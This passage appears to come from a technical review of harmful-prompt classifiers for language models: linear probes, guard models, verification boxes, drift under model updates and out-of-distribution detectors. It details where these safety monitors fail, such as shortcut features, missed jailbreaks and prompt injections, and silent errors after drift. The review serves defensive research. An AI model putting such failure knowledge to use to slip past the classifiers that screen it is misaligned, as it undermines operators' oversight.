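In nine of the 14 combinations of language model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. A threshold set too high for the new data would not explain this, because it would make the probe miss harmful prompts but flag even fewer harmless ones. Changing the threshold cannot fix a score that ranks texts in the wrong order, so these probes had probably learned something other than harm.

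One possibility is that the probe may rely on the form of the request. Alpaca consists largely of instructions and ForbiddenQuestions of questions, so a probe could separate the two without any information about harm. Such a probe could misclassify AdvBench's harmful requests as harmless because they are mostly instructions, like Alpaca's requests.

### How a shortcut misplaces the boundary

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates. The first is positive for harmful content and negative for harmless content. The second is positive for questions and negative for instructions. All the harmful training examples are questions at $(1, 3)$, and all the harmless ones are instructions at $(-1, -3)$.

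If a linear head starts with zero weights, its final weights must be a multiple of $(1, 3)$, because training only adds multiples of the training embeddings. Suppose it ends with $w = (0.5, 1.5)$ and a bias of 0.

| Text | Embedding | In the training data? | Score | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question | (1, 3) | Yes | 5 | 0.993 |
| Acceptable instruction | (−1, −3) | Yes | −5 | 0.007 |
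| Harmful instruction | (1, −3) | No | −4 | 0.018 |
| Acceptable question | (−1, 3) | No | 4 | 0.982 |

The head classifies every training example correctly but misclassifies, with high confidence, both kinds of text that were not in its training data. The second coordinate is three times as large as the first and has three times the weight, so it contributes nine times as much to each score.

The weights $(5, 0)$ would give the same training scores as $(0.5, 1.5)$ and classify all four kinds of text correctly. But a weight penalty favours $(0.5, 1.5)$, because its length is about 1.6, compared with 5 for $(5, 0)$. The same penalty that removes leftover weights therefore makes this error more likely.

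Training produces a shortcut's weight because the training embeddings vary with the label along the shortcut's direction, whereas a leftover weight keeps its random starting value. Adding correctly labelled harmful instructions and acceptable questions to the training data would make the shortcut less useful.

### Removing the harm and keeping the form

Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether their probes had learned shortcuts. They had trained the probes on the original harmful datasets and on either Alpaca or Dolly. For the test, they used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt with harmless content while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify the cleaned prompts as harmless.

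The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the cleaned prompts. With Llama 3.1 8B and Alpaca, for example, the probe classified 99.5% of held-out prompts correctly but accepted only 20.6% of the cleaned AdvBench prompts. Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly as the support vector machine used in the main tests.

The researchers then had GPT-4o reword the cleaned prompts without changing their harmless meaning. The table shows the share of prompts that probes trained with Alpaca accepted before and after rewording.

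| Language model | Cleaned AdvBench | Reworded AdvBench | Cleaned HarmBench | Reworded HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.4% | 82.7% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6% | 96.0% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 26.4% | 99.8% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

This is good evidence that phrasing affects the verdict, but the cleaned prompts are not perfect controls. GPT-4o was told to replace harmful words with harmless ones that sounded or looked similar, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Some of the cleaned prompts may be odd text, and rewording could have made them more natural as well as changing their form. Rewording the original harmful prompts too would help. If the probes then classified those as harmless, phrasing would clearly matter more than harm.

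The probes also reacted to individual words. They flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a collection of safe questions that contain alarming words, such as one about killing a Python process (stopping a computer program).

A naive Bayes classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% accuracy on held-out examples from the same datasets. High accuracy on these datasets therefore requires no understanding of harm, though this does not prove that the probes used vocabulary.

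When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models directly whether prompts were safe, the models correctly classified at least 96.5% of the prompts in AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes are at fault. However, the direct question is part of the input and changes the activations. The models may compute whether a prompt is harmful only when asked, in which case the activations available to the probes might represent harm less clearly.

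### Features that identify the dataset

Fomin looked for shortcuts among the features that a probe used. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Researchers call each entry in the list a feature and hope that it corresponds to one recognisable concept. For Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 131,072 entries, and about 47 of them are nonzero for a typical token.

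Fomin trained a linear classifier on these features, then retrained it with each dataset left out. If feature $j$ has the weight $w_j$ in the full classifier and $w_j^{(-i)}$ without dataset $i$, its retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature whose weight falls from 0.8 to 0.2 when one dataset is missing has a retention of at most 0.25. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts for Llama, compared with 44% for Gemma 3 27B. Llama's share depends on the cut-off, ranging from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

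Eight of the 14 features were active about as often on harmful as on harmless prompts and mainly helped identify which dataset a prompt came from. Email formatting, for example, points to Enron. The other six were much more active on harmful prompts, so they looked like real signs of harm until Fomin left out a particular dataset. One kept only 3% of its weight without the Jayavibhav dataset.

A feature can have low retention without being a shortcut. If two features carry nearly the same information, a small change in the data can move weight from one to the other without changing what the classifier relies on. Removing the 14 shortcuts changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap. But these are only 14 of 131,072 features, and the others may carry the same information about the datasets.

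A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy using the sparse features, whereas always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time. Most of the datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so knowing the dataset often reveals the label.

Some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to identify harm, so removing all of it can make a classifier less accurate. When Fomin deleted the 16 directions in the original activations that best identified the datasets, accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points on average. The changes ranged from a gain of 21 points on one collection of prompt injections to a loss of 34 on another. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. Six other standard methods, including giving small datasets more weight, did not close the gap either.

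### New prompts for ten guard models

Young's November 2025 comparison of ten guard models suggests that fine-tuned models have similar problems. It uses 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones, of which 135 are harmful and 10 harmless. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones, a gap of 57.2 points. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest gap, 6.5 points, with accuracy falling from 56.2% to 49.7%.

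About 38% of the public prompts and 7% of the new ones are harmless, so a model that accepts nearly everything would score worse on the new prompts even if they were no harder to classify. Young's overall results allow a rough correction for this. Llama Guard 3 8B has a reported gap of 26.2 points, but most of it comes from the mix of prompts, since the model caught about 21% to 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% to 27% of the harmful new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B still has a gap after the correction, having caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and 29% to 36% of the harmful new ones. These figures are approximate, partly because Young's counts for the individual sources add up to 100 more prompts than the stated total.

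Young suggests that Qwen3Guard-8B's training data may have included the public test prompts, which is known as contamination. The model may instead have overfitted to the style of public benchmarks without having seen the test prompts. Young acknowledges that the data cannot distinguish the two explanations. The new prompts also differ from the public ones in style, because Young wrote many of them to sound like professional enquiries. A researcher could separate the explanations by writing new prompts in the style of the public benchmarks. A model that had memorised the test prompts should do worse on these, while a model that had only learned their style should do about as well as before.

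Some of the apparent errors may also be disagreements about labels. One of Young's examples of a new prompt is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?", a question many services would want to answer. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a guard model trained on a different policy could reasonably accept some of these prompts.

Young also tested Qwen3Guard-8B with seven sets of instructions for the classification task. Its accuracy varied by only one point, which Young considers a sign of true semantic understanding. But each set of instructions was the same for every prompt, so the test cannot show whether the model relies on shortcuts in the prompts themselves.

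### Evidence that activations encode harm

Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about probes. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, they conclude that language models clearly encode harmfulness regardless of how a prompt frames it. They used WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, with direct and evasively framed examples of each. They trained a six-layer neural network on the final-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and it separated harmful from harmless test prompts with an AUROC of 0.98.

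WildJailbreak avoids the problem in the two-coordinate example because harmful and harmless prompts both occur with each kind of framing. Framing alone cannot predict the label, so the result is evidence that the activations contain other information about harm. It is weaker evidence that the encoding is linear, because a six-layer network can learn curved boundaries. Saglam and colleagues also used linear classifiers to study the four groups. They found that direct harmful and direct harmless prompts were clearly separated, but the two evasively framed groups overlapped somewhat.

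The training and test prompts both came from WildJailbreak, so they could share other shortcuts. The only outside test used HarmBench's 400 direct harmful requests, which may resemble those in WildJailbreak. HarmBench contains no harmless prompts, so the test could not measure how often the network flags unfamiliar harmless text. Saglam and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions about harm depend on one dataset.

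Another of their experiments shows how easily a probe could learn a shortcut. They compared the same questions with and without a 15-token sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning. In the later layers of the language models, a linear classifier could separate the two versions. If a linear classifier can detect one added sentence so clearly, it can probably detect a dataset's usual phrasing or formatting too.

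In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, a paper at the computational linguistics conference EACL, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) go further and claim that monitoring internal representations is significantly more robust than using existing guard models. They trained a separate linear probe for each area of use, such as finance or education, with 500 labelled examples and another 100 to choose the best layer. The table compares probes on a 3-billion-parameter language model with the best guard model in each test.

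| Test | Probe's F1 score | Best guard model's F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.990 | 0.875 |
| Education | 0.925 | 0.787 |
| Prompt injection | 0.874 | 0.683 |
| Implicit hate speech (ToxiGen) | 0.744 | 0.668 |

Each probe was trained on examples from the same dataset it was tested on, while the guard models were given no such training for the comparison. The results show that 500 examples can be enough to build a good classifier for a known kind of text, which is useful to an operator who can label that many of its own messages. They don't show that the probes would work on other kinds of text. Training on every area except finance and then testing on finance would be a fairer test of robustness.

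The prompt-injection test appears to use the same collection of 5,000 Qualifire prompts as Fomin's study. In that study, leaving the collection out of training reduced a probe's accuracy from 95.8% to 77.8%.

Ermellino and colleagues also present an experiment as evidence that the probe's direction has a causal role, but it does not show how the language model uses that direction. They moved the activations of unsafe prompts against the probe's weight vector and fed them back into the probe, which then accepted almost all of them. Moving an activation against the weights always lowers a linear probe's score, and they did not continue the language model's computation from the altered activations.

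In one comparison in Fomin's study, neither the probe nor Llama Guard had trained on examples from the test dataset. At a threshold where the probe flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts, close to Llama Guard's 3.0%, it caught 65% of plain harmful requests, while Llama Guard caught 97%. The probe did better on attempts to get past a chatbot's safety training, catching 60% to Llama Guard's 29%, and on prompt injections hidden in documents, catching 53% to Llama Guard's 27%. Llama Guard was trained to recognise harmful requests, while the probe's training data included other collections of both kinds of attack, so each did better than the other on text closer to its own training data.

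## Testing a classifier directly in embedding space

The studies of unfamiliar text could find errors only on the texts they used. Researchers can instead directly examine the vectors that a linear head scores, which lets them check a whole region of the embedding space with one calculation. They can also shift existing embeddings to imitate an update to the language model beneath a fixed classifier, and see how the verdicts change.

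### Drawing a box around harmful text

Red-teamers search for inputs that a system handles badly, but they cannot prove that none remain. Formal verification means proving that a system behaves correctly for every input in a given set. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for three guard models. They fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B on Aegis 2.0, a general safety dataset, and gave each a linear head. They then computed embeddings for 10,000 harmful texts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated hate speech, and drew a box around those embeddings.

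The box contains every vector whose $i$-th coordinate lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the lowest and highest values of that coordinate among the 10,000 embeddings. The researchers first rotated the axes to follow the directions in which the embeddings vary most, which makes the box tighter. They rotated the head's weights the same way, so every score stayed the same.

The classifier passes if it labels every vector in the box as harmful. Although the box contains infinitely many vectors, one calculation settles the matter. Each coordinate contributes $w_i x_i$ to the score independently of the others, so the lowest score in the box is

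$$z_{\min} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \min(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i)$$

The vector with the lowest score in the box is at one of its corners. If the classifier gives that vector a probability of harm above the threshold, it does the same for every other vector in the box.

Suppose four harmful texts have the embeddings $(0, 1)$, $(4, 1)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$, and the head has the weights $(1, 2)$ and a bias of $-1$. The texts score 1, 5, 1 and 5, so the head classifies all of them correctly at a probability threshold of 0.5. The box around them runs from 0 to 4 on the first axis and from 0 to 2 on the second. Its lowest-scoring corner, $(0, 0)$, scores $-1$, which gives a probability of 0.27, so the classifier fails the test.

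All three classifiers that Kezins and colleagues tested failed at both thresholds. The classifiers also failed when the researchers sorted the embeddings into clusters and drew a smaller box around each cluster. The researchers conclude that the classifiers have "safety holes" that good test results had hidden.

### How far away the corners are

In many dimensions, the corners of a box are much further from its centre than its faces are. Within a ball of radius $h$, the lowest score is $h\lVert w \rVert$ below the score at the centre. A box of half-width $h$ around the same centre has its lowest score at the corner where every coordinate has moved by $h$ in the direction that lowers the score, for a total drop of $h\sum|w_i|$. If a head has 768 weights of equal size, that corner is $\sqrt{768}$, or about 28, times as far from the centre along the weight vector as the lowest-scoring point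 of the ball.

Real embeddings rarely come near such a corner. If they were spread evenly and independently through the box, the chance of all 768 coordinates falling on the unfavourable side of the centre would be about 1 in $10^{231}$. Under the same assumption, the corner's score would be 48 standard deviations below the average.

The ratio between the box's worst point and the ball's is largest when all axes have equal weight, and it would fall to 1 if one axis determined the whole score. A trained head probably relies mostly on a few axes, so the true ratio for these classifiers may be well below 28. Kezins and colleagues do not report this ratio.

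They also cannot turn the counterexamples into text, which they consider impossible because a single vector compresses the whole message. Some counterexamples may be vectors that no string produces. GPT-2 and Llama, for example, normalise their final vectors, so a distant corner may have the wrong length.

### Texts that already failed

Kezins and colleagues have a good reply to the objection that the holes are only empty corners of the boxes. They ran the classifiers on the texts used to build the boxes and found that several harmful ones already scored below the thresholds. The lowest predicted probability of harm was 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama. The two examples they print look like real misses, since both are lists of sexist or racist statements followed by an irrelevant continuation.

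This reply also makes the geometry unnecessary, because a box that encloses a misclassified text must fail wherever its corners are. The single boxes enclosed all 10,000 texts, so the researchers could have predicted their failures from an ordinary test. It is less clear whether this holds for the smaller boxes, because the clustering method can leave outlying texts out of every cluster.

*NLP Verification* (2024), which develops similar methods for language, notes that boxes are imprecise and that a convex hull would fit better. A convex hull is the smallest shape without dents or gaps that contains all the points. In the four-text example, it is a diamond that excludes the bad corner. But a linear head's lowest score over a convex hull always occurs at one of the original points, so verifying the hull would amount to running the classifier on the 10,000 texts and finding the lowest score.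 Shrinking the region further doesn't help either. *NLP Verification* reports that very small regions contain almost no sentences.

A correct classifier can fail the test if the box contains harmless texts. Kezins and colleagues built GPT-2's box from 9,900 harmful texts and checked it on 200 others, and at least 44 of the 100 harmless ones fell inside. A perfect classifier would label their vectors acceptable and so fail. BERT's box contained almost no harmless texts, so this objection does not apply to it.

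A box that passed would provide a guarantee that ordinary testing cannot, because it would cover new texts as well as old ones, but only texts whose embeddings fall inside it. Llama's box contained only 23 of the 100 new harmful texts. The number of dimensions explains much of this result, although Kezins and colleagues infer from it that Llama scatters harmful text over a vast region. A new text falls outside the box if its value on any one of 4,096 axes is higher or lower than that of every earlier text. With 9,900 earlier texts, we would expect this to happen on an average of 0.83 axes per new text, and if the axes were independent, only about 44% of new texts would fall inside the box. Fitting the axes to the earlier texts lowers this share further. For GPT-2's 768 axes, the same calculation predicts 86%, close to the 83% that Kezins and colleagues found.

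The classifiers were trained on Aegis 2.0, but the boxes came from ToxiGen. The classifiers may have missed the low-scoring texts because these were unfamiliar natural inputs, like those Fomin's probes misjudged.

### The Gaussian-mixture certificate

Kezins and colleagues also describe harmful text with a Gaussian mixture, a sum of $K$ bell-shaped clouds fitted to the 10,000 embeddings. Unlike a box, a cloud gives little weight to places where embeddings are rare. A linear head turns a cloud with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ into a one-dimensional bell curve of scores. If cloud $c$ holds a share $\pi_c$ of the texts, the share of the whole mixture that scores above the threshold $\tau$ is

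$$\sum_{c=1}^{K} \pi_c\, \Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot \mu_c + b - t}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma_c\, w}}\right), \qquad t = \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

$\Phi(s)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $s$. A single cloud with an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 has coverage of $\Phi(1)$, or 84%, at a threshold of 0.5.

The table compares this certified coverage with performance on 100 harmful and 100 harmless ToxiGen texts. The first threshold for each model gives the best balance of recall and false positives on these 200 texts. The second is the lowest score of any of the harmful texts. The two thresholds are the same for Llama.

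| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful texts caught | Harmless texts flagged | Certified coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86% | 6% | 55% |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100% | 59% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85% | 25% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 100% | 83% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 100% | 3% | 80% |

A classifier can have higher coverage than others and still be worse at distinguishing harmful text from harmless text. GPT-2 has the highest coverage at the balanced threshold but the lowest AUROC, 0.82 compared with 0.96 for BERT and 0.99 for Llama. The certificate applies only to harmful text, so a classifier that flagged everything would have 100% coverage. BERT reaches 100% at a threshold that flags more than half of the harmless texts.

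Coverage is also a poor estimate of the share of harmful texts caught. For BERT, the researchers used a single cloud with full covariance, which produces a bell curve with essentially the same average and spread as the 10,000 actual scores. Coverage therefore approximates the share of those scores above the threshold, which they could have counted directly. BERT's coverage is 55%, but it caught 86 of the 100 test texts. Unless those 100 were unusual, the scores do not follow a bell curve. At the lower threshold of 0.13, BERT's coverage rounds to 100% even though at least one of the 10,000 texts scores 0.070.

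The gap for Llama is similar. Its threshold is the lowest of 100 harmful scores, so another text from the same source should fall below it only about 1% of the time, but the certificate implies 20%. The researchers ignored correlations between Llama's coordinates because estimating all of them would take far more than 10,000 texts, and leaving them out may have distorted the spread. The certificate applies to fitted clouds and a linear head, so it does not guarantee anything about messages. The classifiers in the study were also not deployed products.

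### Moving the embeddings under a fixed classifier

Operators often replace a language model with a newer version, which changes the embedding of the same text. They may still keep a probe or another small classifier that takes the model's embeddings as input. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this situation with comments from Civil Comments, half of them toxic. For each of two Qwen language models, they fitted a logistic regression classifier to the embeddings of 7,000 comments, with every embedding scaled to length 1. They then moved the embeddings of 2,000 test comments, scaled them back to length 1 and applied the unchanged classifier.

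They report that AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50 at a drift of $\sigma = 0.02$, which the abstract equates with a turn of about 1 degree. The meaning of $\sigma$ differs among the three kinds of drift they define, but if the 1-degree figure holds, the result would be alarming, because almost any update would move embeddings by more.

| Kind of drift | Meaning of σ | Angle at σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
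| Random noise, different for each text | Standard deviation in every coordinate | 31° to 33° |
| One fixed direction for all texts | Length of the whole displacement | 1.1° |
| Partial rotation | Share of a 90° turn | 1.8° |

Random noise in 1,024 dimensions displaces an embedding by about $0.02 \times \sqrt{1024} = 0.64$. The displacement is almost perpendicular to the embedding, which has length 1, so the embedding turns by about 33 degrees. The smaller embeddings, with 896 dimensions, turn by about 31 degrees. The paper's theoretical explanation assumes this kind of noise, so its headline result probably refers to a turn of about 30 degrees rather than 1.

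The noise is also large compared with the differences between texts. If random pairs of embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.9, a typical coordinate would vary by about 0.01 from text to text. Noise of 0.02 would be twice as large, and equally strong in directions where real texts barely differ. Sahoo and colleagues standardised each coordinate before training, which can give those directions large weights.

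Sahoo and colleagues report that all three kinds of drift reduced AUROC to between 0.46 and 0.52 at the maximum magnitude. These results don't follow from the method as described. Adding the same displacement to every embedding adds the same amount to every score from a linear head, and the rescaling afterwards differs only slightly between texts. The order of the scores, and therefore AUROC, should hardly change.

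The collapse is also oddly sudden. The paper reports a fall of less than 5% at $\sigma = 0.01$ and near-random results above 0.02, but random noise widens the spread of a linear head's scores gradually. If the scores in each class are normally distributed and AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.80 at 0.01, it should still be about 0.72 at 0.02. The paper's own estimate implies an even smaller effect, since a typical score of 1 with noise of 0.6 would leave about 95% of such verdicts unchanged. A difference in how the code processed the original and displaced embeddings could cause a sudden collapse under all three kinds of drift, and would be worth ruling out.

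### Errors made with high confidence

Sahoo and colleagues call an error silent if the classifier assigns the wrong label a probability above 0.8. They report that 72% of errors were silent after the drift. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73 while accuracy fell to 51.7%, so an operator who monitored confidence alone would have seen little sign of the drop in accuracy.

The exact share of errors that are silent, meaning wrong but confident, is uncertain. The paper also reports that 38.4% of all test comments received a confident wrong verdict, which would make about 80% of the errors silent. The mechanism is less doubtful, because displacing an embedding can change the sign of its score without making the score small. Once the verdicts are no more accurate than coin flips, wrong verdicts have about the same confidence as correct ones.

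Sahoo and colleagues also claim that alignment training makes a model's embeddings harder to classify. But they compared a 0.6-billion-parameter base model with a 4-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, so the difference in size could equally explain the result.

They didn't test any real updates, and they list the size of drift in production as an unknown. Operators therefore can't use the simulation to estimate how often an update breaks a classifier.

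### What real updates change

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models using XSTest prompts, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model fine-tuned on another model's written reasoning (distillation). The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees. The probes' AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on another benchmark, OR-Bench.

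A preliminary run allows a closer comparison with the simulation. In successors trained only by reinforcement learning, each prompt's activations moved by about 1 degree on average, and the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002. In the distilled models, the activations moved by roughly 16 to 38 degrees, a range that includes the angle of the simulated noise, but there was no collapse comparable to the simulation's. These angles are only a rough guide because a few very large coordinates can dominate them. Tsatsos also recorded this run less fully than the main one.

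A linear head's scores depend more on the direction in which embeddings move than on the angle they move through. If all texts move the same way, their scores shift together. An update applies the same new network to every text, so much of its effect may be shared, whereas the simulated noise moved each text independently.

Shifting every score by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged but changes how many texts a fixed threshold flags. Suppose the scores of acceptable texts follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold flags 15%.

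*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports this pattern in public models. It covers 16 updates, two of them tested on two datasets, with each threshold set to flag 1% of acceptable prompts before the update. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. The table shows four of the tests.

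| Update | Change in false positive rate | Recall before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat model | ×17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | ×3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | ×1.2 | 73% → 74% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
| Mistral 7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | ×0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The multiples are averages over many random splits of the prompts, so they differ slightly from the ratio of the average rates. The last row is the more dangerous case because the probe began to miss most harmful prompts even though its AUROC was almost perfect.

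A shifted threshold is easy to repair. Shire and Kim ran stored acceptable prompts through the new model and chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. In the nine tests where they report this repair, the false positive rate on other prompts returned to within about 2% of its target. But a new threshold can't restore lost separation between harmful and acceptable prompts, and recall for the first row's probe ended at 35%, below its original 40%. The stored set also has to contain only acceptable prompts, since ten high-scoring harmful prompts among 1,000 raised the threshold so far that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

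AUROC does sometimes fall. Shire and Kim note that an earlier study by Duan often found substantial losses after fine-tuning, and in their own tests AUROC fell by up to 0.11 at layers other than the one they had selected. They tested public models with up to about 9 billion parameters, so the rates may differ for a commercial service.

Updating the guard model carries a different risk because it changes both the network that processes the text and the layer that produces the verdict. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* describes three guard models that developers might specialise by further training on harmless data. After this training, Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to 0%, and all of its outputs became ambiguous. The study attributes this to the loss of the boundary between harmful and harmless activations. The ambiguous outputs could also mean that the model no longer gave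 its verdict in the expected form. Training a new linear classifier on the model's activations would show how much information about harm remained.

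## Detecting inputs that lie far from familiar text

A linear head cannot detect that an input is unfamiliar, so some developers add an out-of-distribution detector, which scores how much an input differs from a set of reference texts. The system can then block an unfamiliar input or send it to a slower classifier or a person. If the reference set contains only acceptable texts, the detector needs no examples of harm, which is useful because nobody can list every kind of harmful request in advance.

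### Three scores for unfamiliar text

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding lies from the average reference embedding, relative to how widely the reference embeddings spread in each direction:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each coordinate and describes how the coordinates vary together. If the coordinates vary independently, the formula divides each squared difference from the mean by that coordinate's variance, adds the results and takes the square root.

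Suppose the reference embeddings have two independent coordinates with mean 0 and variances 9 and 0.01.

| Point | Ordinary distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | $\sqrt{9/9} = 1$ |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | $\sqrt{0.25/0.01} = 5$ |

The two distances rank the points in opposite orders. Many reference texts lie 3 or more from the mean along the first axis, but a distance of 0.5 from the mean along the second axis is five standard deviations. Mahalanobis distance is therefore most sensitive in directions where the reference texts barely vary, and training also corrects a linear head's weights least in those directions. If the texts do not vary at all in some direction, $\Sigma$ has no inverse, so developers usually add a small constant to every variance.

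Mahalanobis distance treats the reference texts as a single cloud. If half of them lie near $-3$ on a line and half near 3, the point 0 has a distance of 0, although no reference text is anywhere near it. The distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour avoids this problem:

$$d_k(x) = \lVert x - x_{(k)} \rVert$$

In this formula, $x_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest reference embedding. The point 0 now scores about 3. With $k = 1$, one odd text in the reference set would make any input near it look familiar, so developers often choose a larger $k$. The score also tends to be higher for topics with few reference texts, even when the input is an ordinary question.

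Perplexity uses a language model's predictions instead of an embedding. For a text with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to three successive tokens, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Random strings have high perplexity, but so does a harmless list of part numbers, and a fluent harmful request has low perplexity.

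### Strange inputs with high likelihood

A density model estimates how likely each input is, but flagging only inputs with low likelihood can miss out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Ganguly and colleagues, citing earlier work by Nalisnick, Choi and others, note that OOD inputs can receive high likelihoods in high-dimensional spaces. This happens partly because the single most likely outcome can be very unlike a typical one.

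If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, because heads is the more likely result of every flip. Yet that sequence practically never occurs. Nearly every sequence that does occur contains about 900 heads, because there are vastly more sequences of this kind, even though each is less likely than the all-heads sequence.

The same thing happens with points drawn from a standard normal distribution in 1,024 dimensions. Almost all of them lie at a distance of about 32 from the mean, yet the density at the mean is about $e^{512}$, or $10^{222}$, times the density at that distance. Similarly, a page of text that repeats one sentence a hundred times can have very low perplexity, because a language model soon predicts each repetition almost perfectly.

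A typicality test flags inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. It compares the input's average negative log-likelihood with the value $H$ expected for ordinary data, and flags the input if

$$\left| -\frac{1}{n} \ln p(x) - H \right| > \varepsilon$$

For the coin, $H$ is 0.325 per flip. The value is 0.105 for the all-heads sequence and 1.204 for a sequence with equal numbers of heads and tails, so a test with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ flags both. It does not flag 900 heads followed by 100 tails, which has exactly the expected likelihood even though the ordering would be very surprising. The test misses this sequence because likelihood reduces each input to one number, which very different inputs can share.

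### The four neighbourhood statistics of T3

T3, the detector in *Trust The Typical*, examines the neighbourhood of each embedding instead of a single likelihood for the text. Ganguly and colleagues adapted it from Forte, a method for images. Three sentence encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) each turn the text into a vector of length 1. For each encoder, T3 draws a ball around every reference text that just reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other reference texts. It draws a similar ball around every test text, using the other test texts. It then computes four statistics for each test text:

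- Precision is 1 if the test text lies inside at least one reference text's ball, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of reference balls that contain the test text, divided by $k$ times the number of reference texts.
- Recall is the share of reference texts that lie inside the test text's own ball.
- Coverage is 1 if the test text's ball contains at least one reference text, and 0 otherwise.

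Suppose $k = 1$ and the reference texts lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, so each one's ball has a radius of 1. A batch contains test texts at 1.4, 2.2 and 9.0. The table gives the statistics for the texts at 1.4 and 9.0, and the last column shows the effect of adding another test text at 9.2.

| Statistic | Text at 1.4 | Text at 9.0 | Text at 9.0, with another at 9.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0 | 0 |
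| Density | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Recall | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Coverage | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Without the text at 9.2, the test text nearest to 9.0 is at 2.2, so the ball around 9.0 is large enough to contain the reference text at 3. Adding the text at 9.2 shrinks the ball until it contains no reference text. Recall and coverage therefore depend on which other texts are in the batch.

Computing four statistics with each of three encoders gives twelve numbers per text. A density model then learns which combinations are usual for safe text. Ganguly and colleagues tried two models, a Gaussian mixture and a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of its training examples. Despite the detector's name, the mixture version flags only texts with low likelihood and does not run the two-sided test above. However, the likelihood problem should be milder with twelve numbers than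 with a thousand.

The paper proves that the statistics can distinguish two distributions as the number of texts grows, but the proofs concern averages over many texts. For example, suppose there are equal numbers of test and reference texts, $k = 5$, and safe text is half as dense as harmful text in some region. By the paper's formula, a harmful text there has a coverage of 1 with probability $1 - e^{-2.5}$, or 92%, compared with 99% if the densities were equal. Averages over enough texts would show this difference, but a single request with a coverage of 1 could easily come from either group.

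### Results on toxic text and harmful requests

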